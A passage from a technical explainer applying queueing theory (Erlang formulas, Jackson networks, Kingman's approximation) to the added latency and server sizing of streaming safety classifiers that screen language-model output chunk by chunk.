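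*Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller delay of less than 0.5 milliseconds per token for a similar probe with 20 million parameters, at the same prompt and answer lengths. Over 1,024 tokens, that would add at most about half a second, compared with 2.4 seconds for ADTGuard. The two figures aren't a fair comparison of the designs, because the teams used different chips and ADTGuard's figure also includes everything that lengthens a request, such as copying each verdict from the chip to the host computer.

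Running the probe at the same time as the model could hide part of this delay, since a check takes much less time than a step. But the two would then have to share the same chip.

### Answers that a classifier flags

All the delays so far are for answers that pass. When a classifier flags an answer, checking during generation can save time. Yu and colleagues found that SentGuard flagged unsafe answers after 5% to 27% of their tokens, on average. This saved 64 to 451 tokens per answer, depending on the test set. At 80 tokens a second, the user would receive a refusal 0.8 to 5.6 seconds sooner than if the system held the whole answer.

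Replacing flagged text takes extra time. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a system that, when the streaming classifier flags text, goes back to an earlier point in the answer and has the model try again, up to five times. Users waited for an average of 70 additional tokens, or 101 when the model reasoned before answering. At 80 tokens a second, those waits are 0.9 and 1.3 seconds. The test prompts were mostly attempts to obtain harmful answers, so the average wait for ordinary users would be much lower.

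### Why averages understate the delay

The published figures are averages, and they don't include time spent waiting behind other users' calls. Even for a single stream, using an average in these formulas underestimates the delay when some checks take longer than others.

Take the term max(0, d − g) from Yu and colleagues, and suppose that a check takes 20 milliseconds nine times out of ten and 180 milliseconds the tenth time. (The numbers are invented.) The mean is still 36 milliseconds. At 80 tokens a second, a chunk takes 125 milliseconds to write, so putting in the mean gives:

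max(0, 36 − 125) = 0

But each slow check overruns by 55 milliseconds, so the true average is:

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 55 = 5.5 milliseconds per chunk

A fast check finishes 105 milliseconds early, but this can't offset an overrun, because a chunk can't appear before the generator has written it. The function max(0, x) is convex, which means its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average.

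If the generator can get only one chunk ahead of the classifier before it has to wait, the overruns add up. Over 15 overlapping checks they come to 82.5 milliseconds, and the final check adds another 36. The average delay is then 118.5 milliseconds, more than three times what the formula gives with the mean.

A larger buffer reduces the average delay, because the generator can keep writing during a slow check and the classifier can catch up afterwards. The recursion then gives an average delay of about 42 milliseconds. The reader would still see occasional pauses, because the gap between two chunks is 285 milliseconds instead of the usual 125 when a slow check follows a fast one.

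Chunks also vary in length. SentGuard's software cuts the text at commas, decimal points and the ends of sentences. At 80 tokens a second, a two-token chunk takes 25 milliseconds to write, which is less time than a 36-millisecond check of the previous chunk. Short chunks can therefore cause delays even if every check takes the same time.

Kavumba and colleagues' estimate of extra tokens has the same weakness. Suppose the 8B classifier took 8.5 milliseconds for half its decisions and 10.5 for the other half. The mean would still be 9.5 and the decision ratio 0.969, so the formula would predict no extra tokens, even though at least half the verdicts would arrive after the next token.

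The error can be far larger if checks get slower as the answer grows. In the earlier invented example, where a call takes 27.5 milliseconds plus 0.1 per token read, the average call over a 1,600-token answer takes 108 milliseconds. This is less than the 125 milliseconds it takes to write a chunk, so the formula gives a delay of 108 milliseconds for the last chunk. But once the answer passes 975 tokens, every call takes longer than 125 milliseconds and the delay builds up. The recursion shows that the last chunk actually appears 2.1 seconds late.

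## Sizing one classifier stage with the Erlang formulas

A SentGuard call takes 36 milliseconds if a server is free. When many answers share the stage, a call may have to wait for other users' calls first. In the running example, the generator needs 125 milliseconds to write the next chunk, so a call can wait up to 89 milliseconds and still finish before that chunk is ready, without slowing the stream. If the average sojourn time (waiting plus service) exceeds 125 milliseconds and the classifier takes an answer's chunks one at a time, the stream keeps falling further behind.

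The classical formulas show how busy a stage can be before this happens. They rest on several assumptions:

- Calls arrive as a Poisson process at a constant average rate, and slow verdicts don't reduce that rate.
- Service times are independent of each other and of the arrivals. Unless stated otherwise, they follow an exponential distribution.
- All servers are equally fast, and each handles one call at a time.
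- Calls wait in a single queue of unlimited length, any free server takes the call at the front, and no call gives up. Two chunks of the same answer can be in service at once.
- The stage has been running long enough for its averages to settle.

All the waiting times calculated here for SentGuard are illustrations. Nobody has measured them.

### One server

The mean sojourn time of an M/M/1 queue follows from Little's law in a few steps. Let s be the mean service time. A call that arrives finds L other calls in the stage on average, because Poisson arrivals are independent of how full the stage is. Each of those calls needs another s on average. This includes the one in service, since exponential service times are memoryless. Adding the new call's own service gives:

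W = L × s + s

Little's law replaces L with λ × W, and λ × s is the utilisation ρ, so:

W = ρ × W + s

W = s ÷ (1 − ρ)

The average SentGuard call spends 72 milliseconds in the stage at 50% utilisation and 180 milliseconds at 80%. The mean reaches 125 milliseconds at 71% utilisation, where 1 − ρ = 36 ÷ 125 = 0.288. One server can therefore screen about 1.24 answers a second while keeping the average check hidden, compared with the limit of 1.74 from the bottleneck law.

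Each answer in progress adds 0.288 to the utilisation of a single server. The mean sojourn time rises abruptly, from 85 milliseconds with an average of two answers in progress to 265 milliseconds with an average of three.

Many checks are late even when the average check is on time. The sojourn time in an M/M/1 queue also follows an exponential distribution, so the share of checks that take longer than t is e^(−t/W). At 71% utilisation, 37% of checks take longer than 125 milliseconds. Even on an almost idle server, 3.1% do, because an exponential service time is occasionally that long. Keeping late checks to 5% or less would require utilisation below 14%.

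### Other service times

Real service times are rarely exponential. Felix Pollaczek published the solution for a single server with any distribution of service times in 1930, and Aleksandr Khinchin restated it in terms of probability two years later. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula for the mean is:

mean waiting time = s × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + V) ÷ 2

V is the squared coefficient of variation of the service times, which is their variance divided by the square of their mean. It is 0 for constant times and 1 for exponentially distributed ones.

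The last factor comes from the call that is already in service when another arrives. If every service takes 36 milliseconds, the new call arrives halfway through on average and waits 18 milliseconds for that service to finish. If service times vary, the new call is more likely to arrive during a long service, because long services take up more of the total time. The average time remaining is then s × (1 + V) ÷ 2.

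The table gives the mean sojourn time for three distributions of check time, each with a mean of 36 milliseconds. The uneven distribution is the invented example from the discussion of averages, where nine checks in ten take 20 milliseconds and the tenth takes 180, which gives a V of 1.78.

| Utilisation | Constant | Exponential | Uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40.5 ms | 45 ms | 48.5 ms |
| 50% | 54 ms | 72 ms | 86 ms |
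| 70% | 78 ms | 120 ms | 153 ms |
| 80% | 108 ms | 180 ms | 236 ms |
| 90% | 198 ms | 360 ms | 486 ms |
| Utilisation at which the mean reaches 125 ms | 83% | 71% | 64% |

Making every check take the same time would halve the average wait compared with exponential service, but wouldn't remove it, because calls would still bunch up. Yu and colleagues published only the mean service time for SentGuard, so its threshold could be any of these, or lower if a few checks are very slow.

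### Several servers

The formulas for stages with several servers go back to Erlang's most important paper, published in 1917. In it, according to Heyde's *Erlang, Agner Krarup*, Erlang calculated the distribution of waiting times and the share of calls lost at an exchange with a fixed number of channels, Poisson arrivals and exponential call lengths.

The loss formula, Erlang B, applies to a stage with no waiting room, which turns a call away if all c servers are busy. Let a be the offered load. In the long run, the number of busy servers rises from k − 1 to k as often as it falls from k to k − 1. Arrivals cause the rises, at a rate of λ. When k servers are busy, they complete k ÷ s calls a second between them. The two flows balance only if having k servers busy is a ÷ k times as likely as having k − 1 busy. Working up from zero, the probability of k busy servers is proportional to aᵏ ÷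 k!, and the probability that all c are busy is:

B = (aᶜ ÷ c!) ÷ (1 + a + a² ÷ 2! + … + aᶜ ÷ c!)

The powers and factorials become too large for ordinary computer arithmetic when there are hundreds of servers. A recursion avoids them by adding one server at a time, starting from B(0) = 1:

B(n) = a × B(n − 1) ÷ (n + a × B(n − 1))

For an offered load of 8 erlangs, the first three steps give 0.889, 0.780 and 0.675, and the tenth gives 0.122. Ten servers without a queue would reject about 12% of calls, and it would take 15 servers to bring this below 1%. If the software released a chunk unchecked whenever it couldn't get a server, about 12% of chunks would reach the reader without their own check. SentGuard's next call would still include the missed text in its prefix, but if the missed chunk were the last one, there would be no later call to cover it.

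Erlang B needs fewer assumptions than the other formulas. Virtamo's *Loss system* explains that if arrivals are Poisson, the formula holds for any distribution of service times with the same mean.

If calls can wait, the share that have to is given by Erlang C, which is easiest to compute from B:

C = c × B ÷ (c − a × (1 − B))

For 8 erlangs on 10 servers:

C = 10 × 0.1217 ÷ (10 − 8 × 0.8783) = 0.409

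So 41% of calls wait. While all the servers are busy, they complete calls c times as fast as one server would, and the queue behaves like an M/M/1 queue with a service time of s ÷ c. A call that has to wait does so for s ÷ (c − a) on average, which gives:

mean waiting time = C × s ÷ (c − a)

With s at 36 milliseconds, the mean wait is 0.409 × 36 ÷ 2 = 7.4 milliseconds. A single server at the same 80% utilisation would have a mean wait of 144 milliseconds.

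In the running example, a service that delivers 10 answers a second has an offered load of 5.76 erlangs. The bottleneck law gave six servers as the minimum. The Erlang formulas show what a few more would achieve:

| Servers | Utilisation | Calls that wait | Mean wait | Mean sojourn time | Calls over 125 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 96% | 89% | 134 ms | 170 ms | 50% |
| 7 | 82% | 54% | 15.5 ms | 51.5 ms | 7.0% |
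| 8 | 72% | 30% | 4.9 ms | 40.9 ms | 3.9% |
| 9 | 64% | 16% | 1.8 ms | 37.8 ms | 3.3% |

Adding a seventh server cuts the mean wait by almost 90%. Adding a ninth makes little difference, because most of the calls that are still late take more than 125 milliseconds for processing alone. Only a faster classifier or larger chunks would help with those calls.

These figures depend on exponential service times. No exact formula of comparable simplicity exists for several servers with an arbitrary distribution.

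### Why a shared queue helps so much

The average wait drops from 144 milliseconds to 7.4 for two reasons. First, fewer calls have to wait, because the single server is busy 80% of the time, while all ten servers in the pool are busy only 41% of the time. Second, calls that do wait get a server sooner, after an average of 18 milliseconds instead of 180. Ten servers at 80% utilisation have two servers' worth of spare capacity to clear a queue, while a single server has a fifth of one.

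Ten separate servers, each with its own queue, would have the same total capacity as the pool, but their waiting times would match the single server's.

The pool can also run at a much higher utilisation while keeping checks hidden. With ten servers, the mean sojourn time reaches 125 milliseconds at about 96% utilisation, compared with 71% for a single server. At 80% utilisation, 4.3% of calls to the pool take longer than 125 milliseconds, compared with half on a single server.

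A threshold of 96% leaves little margin. The mean wait can't exceed s ÷ (c − a), so spare capacity of 0.4 servers keeps the mean sojourn time below 125 milliseconds in a stage of any size. But two more answers in progress add 0.58 erlangs, which is more than that spare capacity. Sojourn times also vary widely, so about 39% of calls are late when the ten-server pool is at its threshold.

Prefix caching can reduce the benefit of pooling if it ties each answer's calls to one server. Suppose it splits ten servers into separate queues, each at 80% utilisation with a mean sojourn time of 180 milliseconds. A shared queue without the cache would have a shorter mean sojourn time as long as each call took less than about 43.7 milliseconds, which is 21% longer than with the cache. At 45 milliseconds, the pool would saturate. For long answers, where caching can cut the service time by much more than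 a fifth, separate queues could easily be the better choice. A router that sends calls to the server with the stored text, but uses another when that one is busy, would recover part of the benefit of pooling.

### Adding servers as the load grows

An operator whose traffic quadruples can keep waiting times down with fewer than four times as many servers. Technion's *QED (QD, ED) Queues*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a call centre that receives 300 calls an hour, each lasting five minutes on average. The offered load is 25 erlangs, which thirty agents handle at 83% utilisation with a mean wait of 15 seconds. The table shows how many agents the centre would need at four and nine times the load, depending on what its manager wants to keep constant.

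| Kept constant | 25 erlangs | 100 erlangs | 225 erlangs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation (83%) | 30 | 120 | 270 |
| Share of callers who wait | 30 | 110 | 240 |
| Mean wait (15 seconds) | 30 | 107 | 233 |

Keeping utilisation constant is wasteful. With 120 agents, the mean wait would be only half a second.

In the middle row, the number of spare agents rises from 5 to 10 to 15 as the load rises from 25 to 100 to 225. The spare capacity is the square root of the load each time. This is the square-root staffing rule:

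servers = a + β × √a

The square root comes from the size of random fluctuations. If a stage had unlimited servers, the number of busy ones would follow a Poisson distribution with mean a and standard deviation √a. At a load of 100 erlangs, that number would typically vary by about 10, or 10%, and at 10,000 erlangs by about 100, or 1%. β is the spare capacity the operator provides, measured in standard deviations.

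Halfin and Whitt (1981), in *Heavy-Traffic Limits for Queues with Many Exponential Servers*, gave the rule its theoretical basis. They let the number of servers grow and utilisation approach 1 together, at rates that keep the probability of finding all servers busy constant. This combination, now known as the Halfin–Whitt regime, resembles a typical large system, in which some arrivals wait and some don't. Earlier approximations for busy systems varied only one of the two quantities. If utilisation approaches 1 while the number of servers is fixed, almost every arrival has to wait, and if the number of servers grows while utilisation is fixed, almost none do.

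In this regime, the share of calls that wait approaches a limit that depends only on β:

share that waits = 1 ÷ (1 + β × Φ(β) ÷ φ(β))

Φ(β) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below β, and φ(β) is the variable's density at β. Half of all calls wait when β is 0.5, 22% when it is 1, 10% when it is 1.42 and 2.7% when it is 2.

As load grows, the share of calls that wait settles between zero and 100% only if spare capacity grows in proportion to the square root of the load. Gopalakrishnan and Zhong (2023), in *Some Asymptotic Properties of the Erlang-C Formula in Many-Server Limiting Regimes*, show that the share approaches 100% if spare capacity grows more slowly than this and zero if it grows faster.

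In an example from Technion's notes, each service takes six minutes and there is always one more server than the load in erlangs. As the load grows from 1 erlang to 900, the share of callers who wait rises from 33% to 96%, but the mean wait rises only from 2 minutes to 5 minutes 45 seconds and can never exceed six minutes. The same policy would keep SentGuard's mean wait below 36 milliseconds at any size, so the average check would stay hidden. But losing a single server would make the queue grow without limit.

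The limit formula is reasonably accurate even for small stages. Janssen, van Leeuwaarden and Zwart compare it with exact values in *Refining square root staffing by expanding Erlang C*. For β = 1, the formula gives 22.3% as the share of calls that wait, while the exact share is 38.2% with one server, 27.0% with ten, 23.8% with a hundred and 22.8% with a thousand.

They also computed how many servers each load requires if at most a given share of calls may wait. The table shows their figures rounded up to whole servers and adds the answers per second that each load represents in the running example.

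| Answers per second | Offered load | Servers if 10% may wait | Utilisation | Servers if 0.1% may wait | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1 | 3 | 33% | 6 | 17% |
| 8.7 | 5 | 9 | 56% | 14 | 36% |
| 17 | 10 | 16 | 63% | 22 | 45% |
| 87 | 50 | 61 | 82% | 74 | 68% |
| 174 | 100 | 115 | 87% | 134 | 75% |
| 1,736 | 1,000 | 1,046 | 96% | 1,101 | 91% |

For the 10% target, the square-root rule gives the right number of servers at four of the six loads and one too few at the other two. For the 0.1% target, it gives one or two too few at every load. Janssen and colleagues derive a correction for such strict targets, but an operator can also run the recursion, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

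A fixed utilisation target, such as keeping every stage below 70%, therefore makes little sense. By the 10% standard, 70% would be too high for a stage with 10 erlangs and would waste about 380 servers at 1,000 erlangs. Whitt (1992), in *Understanding the Efficiency of Multi-Server Service Systems*, makes the same point about service systems in general and adds that more variable arrivals or service times lower the utilisation a system can sustain. Bursty traffic would therefore need more servers than the table gives.

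Even the 10% standard may be stricter than a screening layer needs, depending on the release rule. If the system keeps generating while it holds text, then until the last chunk only waits above 89 milliseconds matter. Seven servers would then be enough for 10 answers a second, even though more than half the calls wait. If the generator pauses at each chunk, all 16 waits delay the answer. At the same call rate, they would add a total of about 250 milliseconds per answer with seven servers and 29 with nine.

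When every wait has a cost, the operator can choose β by weighing that cost against the cost of a server. Technion's notes apply this to a common call-centre target of answering 80% of calls within 20 seconds. At 400 erlangs, the target requires 411 agents (β = 0.55). This would be the cheapest choice if a caller's time were worth about a third as much as an agent's. If it were worth five times as much, the cheapest choice would be 428 agents. The 17 extra agents, a 4% increase, would reduce the share of callers who wait more than 20 seconds from one in five to one in a hundred.

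## Predicting the delay of a whole chain with Jackson networks

When a chunk must pass several classifiers in turn, its total delay is the sum of its sojourn times at the stages. The M/M/1 formula gives the average sojourn time at the first stage, where chunks come directly from the generator. The second stage gets chunks from the first, so the formula applies there only if a Poisson stream is still Poisson after it leaves a queue.

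### Burke's theorem

Burke (1956) proved in *The Output of a Queuing System* that if Poisson arrivals enter a queue with exponential service times, in the long run the departures also form a Poisson process with the same rate. This holds for any number of servers.

The rate is no surprise, because a stable queue must release as many chunks as it receives. The pattern is harder to believe, since a busy server releases chunks in quick succession and an idle one releases none. Take a single SentGuard server that receives 20 chunks a second and needs 36 milliseconds for each. In 72% of cases, a departing chunk leaves others behind, and the next departure follows after 36 milliseconds on average. In the other 28%, the stage is empty. The next chunk then takes 50 milliseconds to arrive and 36 to process, or 86 in total. The mean gap between departures is:

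0.72 × 36 + 0.28 × 86 = 50 milliseconds

That matches the mean gap between arrivals. The mixture of short and long gaps also has exactly the exponential distribution that a Poisson process requires.

In MIT lecture notes, Modiano explains the result by reversing time. A graph of the number of chunks in the stage rises by one at each arrival and falls by one at each departure. When the graph is read from right to left, the departures become arrivals. For this kind of queue, the reversed graph is statistically indistinguishable from the original, so the departures must be Poisson, like the arrivals.

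The number of chunks in the first stage now is independent of future arrivals, so the same reversal shows that it is also independent of past departures. Those departures fill the second stage's queue. The lengths of the two queues at any given moment are therefore independent, and each stage can be analysed as if it were alone.

Exponential service times are essential here. *Output Distribution of a Single-Channel Queue* shows that unless the gaps between arrivals and the service times are both exponential, the gaps between departures are not independent. If every check took exactly 36 milliseconds, no two chunks could leave a single server less than 36 milliseconds apart, but 51% of the gaps in a Poisson stream of 20 chunks a second are shorter than that. A stage with unlimited servers is an exception. *The Output of an M/G/∞ Queuing System is Poisson* proves that its departures are Poisson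 whatever the distribution of service times, provided the times are independent. Departures are also nearly Poisson at a stage with so many servers that calls almost never wait.

### Jackson's theorem

James Jackson of the University of California, Los Angeles, extended the analysis to networks of queues, first in *Networks of Waiting Lines* (1957) and then more generally in *Jobshop-Like Queueing Systems* (1963). A job shop is a factory in which each order visits the machines in its own sequence. Jackson reached the general theorem by guessing results for more and more complicated systems and proving each in turn.

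The basic theorem has four conditions. Chunks enter the network as a Poisson process. Service times at every stage are exponential and independent of the arrivals and of all other service times. After stage i, a chunk moves to stage j with a fixed probability pᵢⱼ or leaves the network, regardless of what happened to it earlier. Every stage has a utilisation below 1.

To apply the theorem, an operator first works out how many calls each stage receives. If rⱼ is the rate at which chunks enter stage j from outside, the total rate λⱼ satisfies:

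λⱼ = rⱼ + λ₁ × p₁ⱼ + λ₂ × p₂ⱼ + … + λₖ × pₖⱼ

Each of the k stages has one such equation, and together they are called the traffic equations. In a simple chain, every chunk enters at the first stage and passes through each later stage once, so all the stages have the same arrival rate.

According to the theorem, the number of chunks at each stage has the same distribution as in a separate queue with that arrival rate. For single-server stages, the probability of finding n₁ chunks at the first stage, n₂ at the second and so on is a product with one factor per stage:

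(1 − ρ₁) × ρ₁^n₁ × (1 − ρ₂) × ρ₂^n₂ × … × (1 − ρₖ) × ρₖ^nₖ

This is the product form. Stages with several servers have the same structure, but their factors come from the M/M/c queue.

The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Jackson Networks* states that queue lengths are independent only at the same moment. A long queue at the first stage makes a long queue at the second more likely a little later.

### A chain of three stages

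As an illustration, suppose SentGuard sits between two hypothetical classifiers, one that takes 10 milliseconds per call and one that takes 20. Each stage has one server. In the running example, 20 chunks a second corresponds to 1.25 answers a second.

| Stage | Mean service time | Utilisation at 20 chunks per second | Mean sojourn time at 20 per second | Mean sojourn time at 25 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
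| First | 10 ms | 20% | 12.5 ms | 13.3 ms |
| Middle (SentGuard) | 36 ms | 72% | 128.6 ms | 360 ms |
| Last | 20 ms | 40% | 33.3 ms | 40 ms |
| Whole chain | 66 ms | | 174 ms | 413 ms |

At 20 chunks a second, the average chunk spends 174 milliseconds in the chain, compared with 66 when the chain is empty. The middle stage accounts for 74% of the delay. A 25% increase in traffic raises the average delay to 413 milliseconds, and nearly all of the added delay comes from the middle stage. The chain saturates at 27.8 chunks a second.

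The product form also gives the probability of any combination of queue lengths. At 20 chunks a second, all three stages are empty at once 13% of the time (0.8 × 0.28 × 0.6).

The next table shows how much the operator would gain by improving one stage at a time.

| Change | Mean delay at 20 per second | Mean delay at 25 per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 ms | 413 ms |
| Halve the first stage's service time | 167 ms | 406 ms |
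| Halve the last stage's service time | 154 ms | 387 ms |
| Add a second server to the middle stage | 87 ms | 98 ms |
| Halve the middle stage's service time | 74 ms | 86 ms |

Speeding up any stage except the slowest does little to shorten the total delay. At 20 chunks a second, removing the first classifier, which has a service time of 10 milliseconds, would save only 12.5 milliseconds, while cutting SentGuard's service time by 10 milliseconds would save 74. For a small change, each millisecond taken off a stage's service time reduces its mean sojourn time by 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)² milliseconds, which is 1.6 for the first stage, 12.8 for the middle one and 2.8 for the last.

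The gain from further improvements then drops quickly. Once SentGuard takes 18 milliseconds, its mean sojourn time is 28 milliseconds, and the last stage becomes the largest source of delay.

### Regeneration and escalation

If the generator rewrites a flagged chunk, the new text has to pass the whole chain as well. Suppose this happens to 5% of the chunks that reach the end. The first stage then receives new chunks at 20 a second plus 5% of the chunks leaving the last stage. Since every stage receives the same number, the traffic equations reduce to:

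λ = 20 + 0.05 × λ

λ = 20 ÷ 0.95 = 21.05 calls a second

SentGuard's utilisation rises from 72% to 76%, and its mean sojourn time per visit from 129 to 149 milliseconds. One pass through the chain takes 196 milliseconds on average. The average chunk makes 1 ÷ 0.95 = 1.05 passes, so its total delay is 206 milliseconds, excluding regeneration time. Regenerating 5% of chunks makes checking 18% slower because the repeated checks also delay other chunks. If 28% of chunks had to be regenerated, SentGuard, the middle stage, would saturate.

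Burke's theorem alone isn't enough to prove this result. LibreTexts notes that in a network with loops, the streams between stages are generally not Poisson, because a chunk that has just left a stage may soon return to it. By Jackson's theorem, each stage still has the queue-length distribution it would have with Poisson arrivals. *Decomposition and Customer Streams of Feedback Networks of Queues in Equilibrium* shows that the streams leaving such a network are Poisson.

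The traffic equations also cover escalation. In the earlier cascade, a 12-millisecond classifier passes a tenth of the chunks to SentGuard. At 20 chunks a second, the small classifier's mean sojourn time is 15.8 milliseconds. SentGuard receives only two calls a second, and its mean sojourn time is 38.8. The average delay is:

15.8 + 0.1 × 38.8 = 19.7 milliseconds

If every chunk went to SentGuard, the average delay would be 129 milliseconds per chunk. Even an escalated chunk takes only 55 milliseconds on average, because SentGuard is nearly idle. This result depends on each chunk having the same independent chance of escalation. If suspicious chunks come in clusters, they will wait longer.

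### Percentiles do not add

The mean delay of the whole chain is the sum of the mean sojourn times measured at each stage, even when the conditions of Jackson's theorem fail. Percentiles usually can't be summed this way, although monitoring tools make it tempting to add them.

Take three identical single-server stages in a row, each with a mean sojourn time of W. At each stage, the sojourn times are exponential, so 1% of chunks take longer than 4.6 × W. Adding three of these gives 13.8 × W. But a chunk that is very slow at one stage is usually not very slow at the other two. In a chain like this, the three sojourn times of a chunk are independent of each other. The share of chunks whose total exceeds x × W is then:

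e^(−x) × (1 + x + x² ÷ 2)

This falls to 1% at x = 8.4, so the true 99th percentile is 8.4 × W. Only about one chunk in 9,000 takes longer than 13.8 × W.

Adding the medians of the stages, by contrast, underestimates the median delay of the chain. Each stage has a median of 0.69 × W, so three add up to 2.1 × W, but half of all chunks take longer than 2.7 × W.

Adding up the stages' 99th percentile delays overstates the chain's 99th percentile by less when one stage causes most of the delay. In the chain with SentGuard in the middle, at 20 chunks a second, the three 99th percentiles add up to 803 milliseconds, while the chain's true 99th percentile is 644 milliseconds. SentGuard alone has a 99th percentile of 592 milliseconds.

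Adding the 99th percentile delays of each stage would give the 99th percentile for the whole chain if the same chunks were slowest at every stage. Real chains may fall between that case and fully independent delays, because long text can slow every classifier that reads it. An operator who needs a percentile for the whole chain should therefore measure each chunk's total delay directly.

### Running the checks in parallel

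The alternative to a chain is a fork–join system, which sends each chunk to all the classifiers at once and releases it when the last verdict arrives. The bottleneck is the same as in the chain, but the delay is the longest of the classifiers' sojourn times instead of their sum.

With no other traffic and constant service times, three classifiers that need 10, 36 and 20 milliseconds would finish in 36 milliseconds instead of 66. If the times vary, the slowest verdict often comes from a classifier that happened to be slow on that chunk, so the mean is longer than 36. For n identical classifiers with exponential service times and a mean of s, the average time until the last verdict is:

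s × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

The sum in brackets, called a harmonic number, comes from adding the average waits between verdicts. With three classifiers, the first verdict arrives after s ÷ 3 on average, because any of the three can produce it. Exponential times are memoryless, so the other two still need s each on average, and the next verdict takes another s ÷ 2. The last takes a further s. Three classifiers with a mean of 36 milliseconds each would therefore need 66 milliseconds in parallel and 108 in series. For the uneven chain of 10, 36 and 20 milliseconds, a similar calculation gives 44 milliseconds in parallel.

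Under load, the problem becomes much harder. The same arrivals feed every queue, so a burst lengthens all of them together and the sojourn times are no longer independent. Kemper and Mandjes (2011), in *Mean sojourn times in two-queue fork-join systems*, describe these systems as notoriously hard to analyse. There is one exact result for the mean, which Nelson and Tantawi proved in 1988. It covers two queues with Poisson arrivals and the same exponential distribution of service times:

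mean time until both verdicts = W × (12 − ρ) ÷ 8

W is the mean sojourn time in one queue. When two classifiers run in parallel, the ratio of the mean time until both finish to W falls from 1.5 in an empty system, which is the harmonic number for two, to 1.375 as utilisation approaches 1. At 72% utilisation, two SentGuard-like classifiers would take 181 milliseconds on average in parallel and 257 in series.

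For other cases, Kemper and Mandjes describe bounds on the mean delay for two queues, and the same reasoning applies to three. The mean can't be lower than the mean at the slowest queue, or higher than it would be if the queues were independent. For the three-stage example at 20 chunks a second, these bounds give a mean between 129 and 136 milliseconds, compared with 174 in series. Running the checks in parallel saves at most 46 milliseconds because SentGuard is still the bottleneck. Adding a second SentGuard server to the chain would save 87 milliseconds.

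In tests, the rule of multiplying W by 1.5 for two queues with the same service-time distribution worked well for a wide range of distributions. It fails when both classifiers always take the same constant time, because both verdicts then arrive together and the second check adds no delay.

Parallel checks rule out escalation because every classifier has to read every chunk before any verdict is in. With the same traffic and one server per classifier, no parallel arrangement that includes SentGuard could match the 20-millisecond mean delay of the two-classifier cascade above.

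### What later theorems relax

Jackson's 1963 paper allows the arrival rate to depend on how many customers are already in the network. This can represent a rough form of backpressure, in which generators slow down as unchecked text accumulates. The paper also covers networks in which a customer skips a service if its queue is full. Suppose SentGuard, the middle stage, let chunks through unchecked whenever ten were already there. At 20 chunks a second, about 1.1% would skip it, and the other two stages would behave exactly as before.

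In 1975, Baskett, Chandy and colleagues proved a more general theorem in *Open, Closed, and Mixed Networks of Queues with Different Classes of Customers*. Networks that satisfy its conditions are called BCMP networks, after the four authors' initials. They can contain several classes of customers with different routes, and a customer can change class on the way. The regeneration example therefore no longer needs the unrealistic assumption that rewritten text has the same 5% chance of failing as new text. If rewritten chunks formed their own class and failed half the time, the average chunk would make 1.1 passes, and SentGuard's mean sojourn time would be 173 milliseconds per visit instead of 149.

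The theorem allows four kinds of stage:

- Customers receive service in order of arrival.
- A single server divides its capacity equally among all the customers present (processor sharing).
- There are enough servers that nobody ever waits.
- A single server always works on the newest arrival and resumes interrupted work later.

The last three kinds can have almost any distribution of service times, and a different one for each class. Processor sharing is a rough model of a chip that works on many calls at once and slows down as more arrive. Its mean sojourn time follows the M/M/1 formula for any service-time distribution. At 72% utilisation, a processor-sharing SentGuard server would average 129 milliseconds whether its service times were constant or very uneven. If it took calls in order of arrival, the mean would be 82 milliseconds for constant times and 165 milliseconds for the uneven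 example in which one check in ten takes 180 milliseconds.

BCMP networks can also be closed, with a fixed number of customers circulating forever. This suits a generator that pauses at each chunk. Suppose four answers are always in progress, and each alternates between 125 milliseconds of writing and a check by a single SentGuard server. The generator is modelled as a stage with no queueing. The server then receives 20.6 calls a second, and the mean sojourn time there is 69 milliseconds. An open queue with the same arrival rate would average 140 milliseconds. The closed system has the shorter delay because at most four calls can be present at once, and an answer waiting for a verdict sends no new chunks.

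Baskett and colleagues still require exponential service times with the same mean for every class at first-come, first-served stages, which are the most common kind. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a classifier at such a stage if it takes longer on the later chunks of an answer than on the early ones. It also doesn't cover fork–join systems or chains in which the same long chunk is slow at every stage.

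Whitt and You (2020), in *A Robust Queueing Network Analyzer Based on Indices of Dispersion*, write that networks with exact solutions need "strong assumptions that are rarely satisfied". Many approximations for other networks still treat each stage as a separate queue, as Jackson did. They replace the Poisson arrivals and exponential service times with estimates of how variable each is, since bursts can pass from one stage to the next. According to Whitt and You, these approximations often perform well, but dependence within the streams between stages can cause serious errors.

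## Allowing for variability with Kingman's approximation

The simplest way to drop the Poisson and exponential assumptions is to correct the waiting-time formula with two numbers, one for the arrivals and one for the service times. The British mathematician John Kingman published the correction in 1961:

mean waiting time ≈ s × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (A + V) ÷ 2

As before, s is the mean service time, ρ is the utilisation and V is the squared coefficient of variation of the service times. A is the same measure for the gaps between arrivals. When arrivals are Poisson, A is 1 and Kingman's approximation reduces to the exact Pollaczek–Khinchine formula.

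With the other factors fixed, the wait grows in proportion to the service time. The congestion factor, ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), is 1 at 50% utilisation, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%. The variability factor, (A + V) ÷ 2, is 1 for an M/M/1 queue and 0 if calls arrive at even intervals and all take the same time.

The table applies the formula to a single SentGuard server with a mean service time of 36 milliseconds. The arrival variation of 4 is an invented value. It means the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals is twice their mean.

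| Arrivals | Service times | Mean wait at 72% utilisation | Utilisation at which the mean sojourn time reaches 125 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson (A = 1) | Constant (V = 0) | 46 ms | 83% |
| Poisson (A = 1) | Exponential (V = 1) | 93 ms | 71% |
| Bursty (A = 4) | Constant (V = 0) | 185 ms | 55% |
| Bursty (A = 4) | Exponential (V = 1) | 231 ms | 50% |

With constant service times, the wait is four times as long under bursty arrivals as under Poisson arrivals. If the average check has to finish while the model is writing the next chunk, this reduces the number of answers one server can screen from 1.44 to 0.96 a second. Making every check take the same time halves the wait under Poisson arrivals, but cuts it by only a fifth when A is 4.

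### Where the formula comes from

Take two successive calls to one server. The second call waits as long as the first did, plus the first call's service time, minus the gap between their arrivals. If the result is negative, the second call doesn't wait at all, and the shortfall is the time the server stood idle before it arrived. Squaring this relation and averaging over many calls gives:

mean wait = (variance of gaps + variance of service times − variance of idle times) ÷ (2 × (mean gap − mean service time))

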